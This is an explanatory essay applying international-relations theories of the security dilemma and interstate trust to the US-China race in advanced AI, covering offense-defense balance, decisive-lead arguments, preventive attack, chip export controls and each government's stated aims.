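# Security dilemmas in an AI race between states, and whether trust can overcome them

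## What a security dilemma is, and what trust between states means

A security dilemma is a problem states face when they cannot be certain of each other's motives. A government that sees a rival arming has to judge whether the rival means to defend itself or to attack, then choose how to respond, and it can get either step wrong. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since the early 1950s to explain how governments that want only to be safe can frighten each other into an arms race or war.

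Artificial intelligence (AI) can set off the same process. Suppose neither of two states wants to attack the other. The first worries that hackers could use AI to break into its power grid, so it builds data centres and trains a model to find software flaws before intruders do. Officials in the second state see the data centres being built. The same model could find flaws in their own grid, and they cannot know what the people who will control it intend, so they double their own AI programme as a precaution. The first government knows that it meant no harm, so it takes the doubling as a sign of hostile plans and builds more. Both states have now spent a great deal of money, and each has more to fear from the other than before.

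("The state" in such accounts is shorthand for the leaders, officials and military planners who decide on its behalf.)

### Two levels of the dilemma

Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, split the problem into two levels. The basic one is a *dilemma of interpretation*, in which decision-makers must judge whether another state's military preparations serve only to protect it or are meant to change the existing order in its favour. They then face a *dilemma of response*, in which they must choose whether to respond in kind, to deter the other state, or try to reassure it. Arming against a rival that was merely afraid creates hostility that neither side intended, while reassuring a rival that was planning to attack leaves them open to coercion.

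The British government was in this position in the mid-1930s. It did not know what the new Nazi regime wanted. Confronting Germany over its rearmament might strengthen the nationalism that the Treaty of Versailles had already stirred up, while accepting it might give Germany a head start in an arms race. Britain also could not settle the first level once and then move on to the second, because a sensible government keeps revising its judgment of a rival for as long as it has to deal with that rival.

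Booth and Wheeler trace the uncertainty to two causes, the first of which is that weapons are ambiguous. A gun looks defensive to the person holding it and offensive to the person it points at. Classifying weapons as offensive or defensive does not help much, because a good shield lets a fighter use his sword more freely. Russian and Chinese planners have reasoned this way about American missile defences for years. The Bush administration presented the defences as protection against a limited attack from a country such as Iran or North Korea. Critics replied that the United States could one day strike first at an enemy's nuclear missiles and use the defences to stop the few that survived.

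The other cause is what philosophers call the problem of other minds. Nobody can fully know what another person is thinking. Governments have even more trouble understanding each other, since they often come from different cultures, keep much of what they say secret, and sometimes lie. Security planners also need more confidence than people do in ordinary life, because a mistake can lead to defeat and occupation.

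Time makes things worse. Even a government that convinces a rival of its peaceful intentions today cannot speak for its successors, and Booth and Wheeler quote the political scientist Barry Posen's bleak advice that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible". (How bad the problem gets also depends on two variables that Robert Jervis set out in 1978: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell them apart.)

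The concept of a security dilemma covers only dangers that somebody might intend, so Booth and Wheeler think it is less useful for understanding pandemics or climate change. By the same test, an AI malfunction does not in itself create a security dilemma, but a foreign government's suspicion that somebody caused it deliberately would.

### Herz and Butterfield

Two writers arrived at the idea at about the same time. One was the political scientist John Herz, who coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He began from anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority stands above the groups. Groups that live side by side in anarchy must worry that others will attack or dominate them, so they gather power. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst too. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep gathering power.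 This can happen even if no group means harm, and the groups don't have to be states. Herz thought human societies had grappled with the problem since the dawn of history.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield was more interested in the minds of the people involved. In a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, published in 1950 as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he remarked that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Historians writing long afterwards, he thought, often find that each side was half-right and that a predicament had put them at cross-purposes. (Booth and Wheeler think this is too hopeful about historians, who still disagree about motives even with distance and plenty of documents.) Butterfield thought the root of the trouble was that a government knows its own intentions are peaceful and cannot feel how frightening it looks from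 outside.

Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion, but Herz thought two adversaries could each come to see that the other's apparent hostility was a defensive response to their own moves, as Wheeler recounts in *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008). Herz thought the superpowers had to understand the security dilemma to soften their rivalry, though after the Cold War he grew steadily less confident that the United States was capable of that understanding.

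They also disagreed about how widely the idea applies. Butterfield thought the predicament was present everywhere, whereas Herz thought some conflicts had another cause. Booth and Wheeler, in *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis*, cite Herz's example of Nazi Germany, which may have acted more from ambition than from fear. This disagreement matters at least as much as the one about escape, because measures that reduce a state's fear do not address its ambition.

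### Dilemma, paradox and plain threat

Many writers use "security dilemma" to mean the spiral itself. In the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), Stephen Walt uses it for a process in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe, the others respond in kind, and hostility grows until neither side is better off. Booth and Wheeler call that result the *security paradox*, in which actors who seek only their own security raise the tension between them and all end up less secure. The paradox is one possible result of the dilemma, which is a choice under uncertainty. Using one term for both makes it hard to describe leaders who face the dilemma and handle it well.

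A reply to Walt on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics, argues that states do many things for their security that alarm nobody, such as paying for universities or a youth fitness programme. A spiral starts only when another government interprets a move as threatening, and governments have some choice in how they interpret it. Walt had presented Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a clear case of the security dilemma. The reply objects that if Russian fear made the invasion a natural and necessary response, then Russia faced no dilemma, and that by the same reasoning nobody could call the American invasion of Iraq reckless.

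When a government concludes that the other state is a definite threat, its dilemma gives way to what Booth and Wheeler call a *strategic challenge*. The term describes the government's belief, which may be false. A government that arms against a frightened neighbour can bring about the security paradox while feeling certain that it is meeting a strategic challenge.

Jervis turned this contrast into two models. In his spiral model, both sides act from fear, and better signals can help. In his deterrence model, one side wants to expand, and concessions encourage it to demand more. Critics found this division too neat, because a state may believe it can be safe only if its rival is not, which makes it both frightened and aggressive. Jervis accepted that a state could be both, or could be frightened on some issues and aggressive on others. He described the Cold War as a "deep security dilemma"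 because the superpowers shared an interest in nuclear arms control but were also in an ideological struggle that seemed to offer no path to mutual security.

### Three logics

Leaders rarely have enough time or information to resolve an ambiguous case on its merits, and what they already believe about international politics fills the gap. Booth and Wheeler sort those beliefs into three "logics":

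- *Fatalist logic* holds that states can never escape security competition. With no world government to protect them, they do best to mistrust one another and gather power. Wheeler, in *Trust as a Path to De-Escalation and Frame-Breaking in International Politics*, quotes the view of John Mearsheimer, its best-known defender, that there is "little room for trust among states".
- *Mitigator logic* holds that states can dampen the competition for a time, through shared rules, moderate diplomacy and openness about their forces, but can never eliminate it.
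- *Transcender logic* holds that states compete because of their history and not out of necessity, so that people could in principle build a world order on trust. Its strongest exhibit is the *security community*, a group of states among which war has become practically unthinkable, as in Western Europe.

Booth and Wheeler place their own hopes on the border between mitigating the security dilemma and transcending it. In their account, European governments still cannot be sure of each other's intentions, but members of the European Union no longer target one another, so their remaining uncertainty is about ordinary politics rather than survival.

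In their view, any progress of this kind depends on *security dilemma sensibility*, the ability to see that a rival may be acting from fear and that one's own actions may have caused that fear. Their example is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last leader of the Soviet Union, who began to understand how threatening Soviet forces looked to the West and offered to eliminate the most threatening of them. This sensibility makes a leader take more explanations seriously, but it cannot establish which one is true. A British prime minister with a high degree of it could still have misread Hitler.

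### What trust is

Gorbachev's offers left the Soviet Union more exposed than before, and accepting exposure is central to trust. To trust another actor is to be willing to leave one's interests exposed to it, expecting that it will not harm them. Rathbun (2011) defines trust in much the same way in *Before Hegemony*. A state does not need to trust a rival that cannot harm it, and the British International Studies Association's guide *A-Z of IR* adds that harm must always remain possible.

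Reliance is broader than trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which people rely on and which disappoints them if it breaks, but does not betray them. Most philosophers reserve "trust" for cases where betrayal, or at least being let down, is possible. A government that counts on its rival's fear of retaliation relies on the rival without trusting it in this sense. If deterrence fails, the government has miscalculated and can hardly claim that it was betrayed.

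Trust requires more than hope. A government can hope that its rival will hold back an AI weapon while planning on the assumption that it won't. If it trusted the rival, it would plan differently. Philosophers call one borderline case therapeutic trust. For example, parents might leave their teenagers in charge of the house, even though they suspect it may go badly, because they hope that being trusted will make the teenagers more responsible. A government that makes the first concession to a suspicious rival may be doing something similar.

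Verification means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word. This lowers the risk of dealing with that party, which puts verification in tension with trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, past a certain threshold, the more one monitors and constrains someone, the less one trusts them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* lists as an open question whether a person who watches that closely trusts at all. Inspectors can therefore make an agreement workable between parties who trust each other very little, but the parties still have to trust each other or take their chances on whatever the inspectors cannot see.

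Distrust is more than the absence of trust. A government might neither trust nor distrust a distant country with which it has few dealings. Trust is also usually limited to particular actions, so that A trusts B *to do X*. A navy may trust a rival's captains to answer the radio while distrusting the same country's submarines.

Philosophers worked out most of this with individual people in mind. Ruzicka and Keating (2015), in *Going global*, warn that relations between states are structured differently from the personal and domestic relations that much trust research has studied. Between states, it is not obvious who does the trusting. Haukkala, van de Wetering and Vuorelma (2018), in *Trust in International Relations*, separate trust between leaders from trust within each country and trust between institutions and administrations. For example, two presidents may trust each other even if their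 defence ministries do not.

### Calculation, attitude and disposition

Researchers also disagree about what the expectation of no harm is based on. Some see it as a calculation. The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief that the other side would rather cooperate than exploit one's own cooperation. A government trusts another when it has information suggesting that the other has an interest in keeping the bargain, perhaps because it wants more bargains later. Other researchers see trust as an attitude with emotional and moral content. People who trust in this way expect the other side to do what is right, even when something else would serve its interests better, and feel betrayed if it doesn't.

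In a short seminar paper, Wheeler (2008) defends the moral account with the philosopher Martin Hollis's argument that a pure egoist keeps a promise only until he has a better reason to break it. If both parties are egoists, their promises do not bind them, and their relationship falls short of trust. The argument is strongest where the gain from cheating could be large and sudden. Two states might each have good reason to honour a limit on military AI this year, but a breakthrough could remove one side's reason overnight. A defender of the calculating account can reply that a responsible government should watch for such changes, and that incentives are more reliable than warm feeling between leaders.

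The accounts of trust as a calculation and as an attitude may be compatible. Balzacq (2022), in *Renewing the Study of Trust in World Politics*, treats the cognitive and the emotional as two dimensions of a single relationship, present in varying degrees, and *From trust to trusting* (2025) builds on recent work that studies trust as a practice. The distinction still matters for what trust could achieve, because a calculation about a rival changes a government's estimate of that rival but not the government's own aims. Ali Bilgic's claim that trust can change those aims, a process called "trust-learning", requires something closer to the attitude.

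Rathbun distinguishes kinds of trust by whom one trusts. *Generalised trust* is a person's disposition to trust, which does not depend on knowledge of a particular partner. Two leaders with the same information and interests may therefore choose differently because one is more trusting. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory games. Psychologists asked people beforehand how they expected others to play, then gave them all the same incentives. Those who expected cooperation cooperated more, even in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. People with little generalised trust defected even in games where cooperation would have left both players better off. The trusting players forgave some defections but stopped cooperating with partners who kept defecting, and they were better at judging what sort of player they had faced.

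Rathbun applies this to statesmen. After the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted a universal League of Nations whose members would promise in advance to protect one another and to submit their disputes to outside settlement. The United States was fairly safe behind its oceans, and each additional member might drag it into a war or fail to do its share. Judged by its interests alone, it should have avoided such commitments. Rathbun thinks Wilson's generalised trust explains the choice better than those interests do.

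Rathbun's evidence here is indirect. He infers how trusting Wilson and other politicians were from their speeches and diaries, how much they worried about cheating by other countries, and their positions on domestic policy, on the theory that the political right is less trusting. In the chapter *Anarchical social capital* (2011), he also concedes that even generalised trust may fail to produce cooperation when a breach would have severe consequences. That limit would apply to an AI system that gave one side a decisive military lead.

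*Particularised* trust, or distrust, is directed at a specific actor or group. Rathbun, following the political scientist Eric Uslaner, reserves the term for trust in people like oneself, but it is just as useful for describing a government's distrust of a specific rival. General trust can coexist with particularised distrust. For example, a leader may sign binding treaties with forty countries but refuse to sign one with another country because of its record.

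### Trusting the technology and distrusting its owner

Trust in science and technology is confidence that scientific institutions and their products are competent and well meant. It can be high where trust in a rival state is close to nil. In the missile shield example, a Chinese planner who respects American engineering has more to worry about than one who thinks the interceptors don't work, because only a working shield would make it safer for Washington to strike first. He may accept that the engineers designed it for defence, and even believe that the present administration has no aggressive plans, but he still has to consider what a later president would do with the same interceptors.

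## How advanced AI makes defensive moves look threatening

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, drew such a gloomy picture of states without a world government that he asked, "why are we not all dead?" Part of his answer was that the security dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others, depending on the balance between attack and defence and how easily states can tell them apart.

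### Jervis's four worlds

Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. This depends partly on cost. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defence, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. If striking first brings a large advantage, a government that fears war in a crisis has a reason to start one.

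Governments act on their beliefs about this balance, which can be badly wrong. Before the First World War, European leaders thought that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and win quickly. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches, which would have threatened nobody.

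A rival can tell defence from attack only if the weapons a state needs to protect itself look different from those it would need to attack. In the 1970s, land-based nuclear missiles could either retaliate against cities or destroy the enemy's missiles in a surprise attack, so a rival learned little about intentions by counting them. Submarine missiles were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use for finding other submarines, so each superpower could build more of them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate.

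Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot tell attacking from defensive forces | Doubly dangerous. States that want only safety buy the same weapons as aggressors, and attacking is the best way to protect what they have. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma operates, but more weakly. A state that arms adds more to its own safety than it takes from its rival's. Most of history looked like this. |
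| Rivals can tell them apart | There may be no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can buy different weapons from aggressors, which gives everyone some warning. | Doubly stable. Europe could have been here in the 1900s if its leaders had understood their own technology. |

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states are not always worse off when the balance shifts further towards attack. In their mathematical model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can then deter each other cheaply. They do worse as the advantage moves towards attack, but beyond a certain point they do better again. If the model is right, a technology that tilts the balance moderately towards attack could be worse than one that tilts it a long way.

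### Which world AI belongs to

AI belongs in the top row of the table because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate, which is known as the *dual-use problem*. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss it in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, whereas AI is used throughout the economy and its military and civilian versions often work identically. The same chips, engineers and even the same model may serve a hospital one day and an air force the next, and a satellite photograph of the data centre will look the same in both cases.

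So rivals never get the warning that Jervis hoped for in the bottom row. He thought that even in the top row, a rival could learn something from how much a state spent on arms. With AI this clue is weak too, since a country may spend enormous sums on data centres because its companies expect to profit.

Governments also have trouble judging what a rival's AI can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a government can count planes and missiles but has only imprecise and often mistaken measures of AI capability. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead. One may not know that hackers have already broken into its military systems. Both could enter a war expecting to win.

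Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty is the main danger. She focuses on the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. She argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI invites miscalculation. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, sees speed as the problem, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. The openness that Kreps's argument depends on would also be hard to achieve, since a government that is behind may want to hide its weakness and one that is ahead may want to hide how it got there.

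It is unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Some analysts worry that it will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon guesses that in conventional fighting it will favour defenders, because better sensors and targeting are most useful against troops crossing open ground, as drones have already shown. He adds that if both sides are good at hacking, neither can be sure that its own equipment will work when needed, which should make both more reluctant to attempt complicated operations.

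But he makes an exception for a one-sided lead. A state whose AI could clear every intruder out of its own networks while disabling its rival's communications would find attacking much easier, at least for a while. When states have similar AI capabilities, their situation may therefore resemble Jervis's milder world, in which they can't read each other's intentions but can defend themselves fairly well. It moves towards his doubly dangerous world when a government starts to believe that one state will pull far ahead.

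### The belief in a decisive lead

The usual reason for believing this is that AI progress may compound. AI systems help write software and design chips, which leads to better AI systems that help even more. Researchers call the extreme version an "intelligence explosion". Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the work coding agents already do for AI developers. In most arms races, a state that falls six months behind can hope to catch up by spending more. If AI progress compounds, the gap may grow instead, and a government that waits to see what its rival is doing could lose its chance to respond.

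In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series Situational Awareness (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. It had better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, all technologies that Iraq could understand.

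Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however. A *decisive military advantage* over China or the United States would have to overcome a nuclear deterrent as well as ordinary defences. People who expect such an advantage suggest that superintelligence might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every missile.

Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. He cites the American argument over whether to rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could survive a temporary Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets built it first. A government that believes an AI lead would be decisive is in the advocates' position, and will find even a small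 chance that its rival is racing intolerable.

Fearon thinks the belief is mistaken. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. AI would undo this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

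A state launching such a first strike would have to find several submarines at once, along with trucks, aircraft and buried stores. Thousands of pieces of hardware would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Fearon can't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success, and the defender could reduce them with cheap decoys. A perfect missile shield would face similar problems, and a state that feared one could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities or send them by sea. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence. A state can also guard against hacking by disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly than it does now.

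These arguments mainly concern whether a leader could ever be *confident* of disarming a nuclear rival, and on that question they are hard to answer. Fearon admits that some imaginable AI abilities would defeat them, such as brainwashing the other side's officers, but he complains that one can't plan policy around a machine that can do anything. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to set limits on what a superintelligence could do. They compare people speculating about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

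Fearon's case is less conclusive about how governments would behave. He accepts that if AI weakened existing deterrents, states would scramble to restore them, and that each side's fear of the other's first strike could become dangerous in a crisis. Even a leader who doesn't think a disarming strike would work could worry that the other side's leader does.

Another objection is that gains from AI will spread too slowly to give anyone a sudden lead. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of Power* (2023), compare AI to electricity, which transformed armed forces over decades through the wider economy. Fearon similarly argues that even if an AI system has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, somebody still has to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train the people who will use it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* concludes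 that the advantage of moving first is smaller than one would expect, since enemies adapt and decisive victory over a great power is hard to achieve with any technology.

The historical record supports the view that change will be slow. The comparison with electricity would be weaker if AI could speed up building factories as well as drawing up plans. It also fits software less well than tanks, because a new method of breaking into computers doesn't require an assembly line.

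A third group of sceptics expects espionage to erode any lead. Much of an AI model's value lies in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a spy who copied them would get the result without paying for the research. Theft could plausibly erode a lead that consists of one good model, but it is less likely to do so if the leader also has many more chips, because a stolen model still needs computers to run on. The prospect of theft might not calm anyone either, because a government that expects spies to steal its work has a reason to lock foreigners out and hurry.

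### Attacking before it is too late

A *preventive attack* is an attempt to weaken a rival before an expected conflict, or to remove a threat altogether, by force or by related means such as hacking. A government has a motive to launch one if it thinks its rival will reach superintelligence first and that the winner will then be able to dictate terms. Waiting would leave it weaker, so it may prefer to fight now, even against a rival that has never planned to attack anyone.

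Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to reason this way and predict that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They want to base a system of deterrence on that threat. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the attacks they have in mind, which range from hacking data centres to bombing the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs.

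The fullest RAND analysis, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), is somewhat more reassuring. It sets out the variables that push states towards preventive war and applies them to three scenarios involving AGI. It finds that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is probably because the state with AGI would know the technology was real and might have new means of attack, whereas the state without it, despite having more to fear, would be risking a war over something it had never seen.

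Several other considerations support the low estimate. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, as Rendall and colleagues note, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing bombing a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would also be too poor to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might not even want to stop an American project. It could let the Americans succeed first, copy their work and try to use it better.

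For an attack to become more plausible, a government would need to believe that the lead was decisive, see fairly clear signs that its rival's AI was improving itself, and think it could act without provoking a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think leaders in that position might accept some nuclear risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Governments may be more willing to consider covert sabotage. Mueller observes that the threat of retaliation does little to deter a saboteur who expects to stay hidden, although the attacks that are easiest to hide may also do the least damage.

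Because states act on what they believe about AI, warnings about its power can add to the danger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls this a trap in his newsletter (*Import AI 430*, 2025). People who work on AI policy can tell governments how powerful they expect AI to be, which may make war more likely, or mostly keep quiet, which leaves governments unprepared.

### Chip controls from two capitals

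Most of what the United States does about Chinese AI falls far short of an attack. It relies mainly on controlling advanced AI chips. Since 2022 it has restricted their sale to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 limits such rentals. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

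American officials can see this as a purely defensive step. A chip that trains a chatbot can also train a model to plan missile strikes or break into a power grid. Officials cannot see how a Chinese customer uses its chips, and the customer's promise would offer little protection if the Chinese government later wanted the computing power for its armed forces. Chips, unlike models, are physical objects that officials can count and license. The rule takes no territory and destroys no weapons. If the sales restrictions made sense, it also makes sense to close a gap that let companies get around them.

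An official in Beijing sees that the rule applies to companies whether or not they do military work, so it will hold back translation software and medical research as well as anything the army wants. American companies can still buy the chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a 2026 article in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that the Chinese AI lab Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. If AI progress compounds, a delay of that length would set the lab back by more than the missing months. The official may conclude that the United States is trying to secure a lead that China can never close, and he cannot exclude that possibility by reading the rule.

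Suppose China then puts more money into its own chips, stockpiles foreign ones and becomes more secretive about where its largest computers are. Each step protects it against the next American restriction. To officials in Washington, the same steps look like preparation for a hidden military programme, and they strengthen the case for tighter controls even if neither government wants superiority.

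This ambiguity is hard to remove because computing power has both civilian and military uses. The United States could make its purpose clearer by restricting sales only to the Chinese armed forces and their suppliers, but this narrower rule would be easier to evade because a civilian company could pass the computing power on. A broader rule would protect better but look more like an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

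The objections to the idea of a decisive lead apply to both China and the United States. If AI's military benefits spread slowly, as Ding and Dafoe argue, China has less to fear from a delay of a few months, but the United States also gains less by imposing one. If an American official defends the rule by saying that the country with the best AI will dominate the other, that argument also gives Chinese officials a strong reason to fear the rule.

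Some ways of preparing for advanced AI should cause less alarm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whoever leads, partly by making its AI industry more resilient. Spare capacity and better-protected data centres are about as close as AI policy comes to Jervis's trenches, which protect a state but do little to help it attack. Frelinger and Mueller also recommend developing the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and a Chinese planner would want to know whether those could also be used to attack.

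## Whether the United States and China seek safety or dominance

The story of the chip rule assumed that neither government wants superiority for its own sake. If either does, the other has good reason to be afraid, and explanations will not remove that fear.

### Frightened states and greedy ones

The political scientist Randall Schweller thought that scholars too readily assumed states seek only safety. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), he argued that if every state wanted only to survive, and they all knew it, none would have a reason to arm. States fear each other only when one of them might be an aggressor, and Schweller thought real aggressors had caused much of the rivalry in history. On this view, a true security dilemma exists only when neither state seeks to expand but each is unsure whether the other does.

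(Booth and Wheeler's broader definition also covers a peaceful government that cannot read an aggressive rival.)

Charles Glaser, who defended the idea of a security dilemma in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), thinks uncertainty is enough to start an arms race, even between two peaceful states. He distinguishes states that seek security from *greedy* states, which want territory, wealth, prestige or the spread of their ideology even when they are already safe. A frightened state may do the same aggressive things as a greedy one, such as seizing a neighbour's land as a buffer, so its actions are weak evidence of its motives. A state that sought only security would reveal this by stopping once it was safe. However, offensive realists such as Mearsheimer think great powers rarely feel safe until they are dominant.

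### What the governments say

For AI, the test is to ask how big a lead would be enough. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked almost exactly this of people in Washington who had told her that tighter export controls would put the United States far enough ahead to slow down safely. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer, and that American policies seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better. A country seeking dominance would think that way, but so would a frightened country that couldn't tell how strong its rival was.

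The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows that American officials disagree about what winning means. Senior Biden officials feared that whichever country reached AGI first would gain an irreversible advantage. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar, described victory as a world that runs on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants to preserve America's areas of dominance and, according to Fudan University in Shanghai, said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead.

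Some influential Americans want more than safety. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a group of democracies build a lead in AI and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military. Amodei doesn't speak for the US government, and he defends the plan as protection against a China that might otherwise overtake the democracies. A Chinese official could still reasonably read it as a plan to replace China's government.

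Beijing's stated aims are mostly economic. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), this means an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. The publication Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, Beijing promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

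Chinese leaders also talk about safety, though they often mean the safety of the Communist Party. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, expressed the worries of a government that feels exposed when he warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours, collect state secrets and find flaws in computer systems. He also said that countries with a lead in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology and monopolise industry standards, according to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*.

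Such statements prove little by themselves, since a greedy government would also say it wanted peaceful development. China's position on Taiwan is harder to explain by a desire for safety alone. A government that would want the island even if nobody threatened it is greedy on that issue in Glaser's sense, whatever it thinks about AI. Beijing would say that taking Taiwan is not expansion because the island is already Chinese territory. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

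### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor Chinese leaders talking as if they were trying to get there first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor whose work they draw on, made a similar case with the researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China in 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that the leadership had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt would require.

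China also spends less on AI. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in 2025 the government and state banks committed hundreds of billions more. But private investment in the United States reached $285 billion in 2025 alone. These figures come from New York Times reporting, as summarised by the Greek site enikos.gr in *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*. Qian notes that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Qian also notes that Chinese labs are short of advanced chips and memory.

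These shortages are better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. A government that badly wanted superintelligence but couldn't get enough chips might act much as China is acting now, by spreading what AI it can through the economy and building up its own chip industry.

The strongest evidence that China is racing, or soon will be, comes from its companies. In 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, called AGI inevitable and described it as a step toward superintelligence, as NBC News reported in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), told employees in a memo that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term revenue and that "anything short of the summit is failure," as The Standard reported in *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*.

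Some Chinese researchers are also working on AI self-improvement, which could make a small lead decisive. In September 2026 a group from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage road map to AI that improves itself. In the first stage, an AI system follows improvement procedures designed by engineers. Later it chooses how to upgrade itself and works out what new information it needs, and in the last stage it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. The road map has no timetable. But Zhipu said the same month that about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round would go to its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That is a lot of money for Zhipu, which had raised about $2 billion in total by Transformer's count only months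 earlier.

Beijing was alarmed when Anthropic released Mythos, a model that can find security flaws by itself, and urged Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Zhipu said in August that it had matched Mythos. This is the clearest example so far of the security dilemma in AI.

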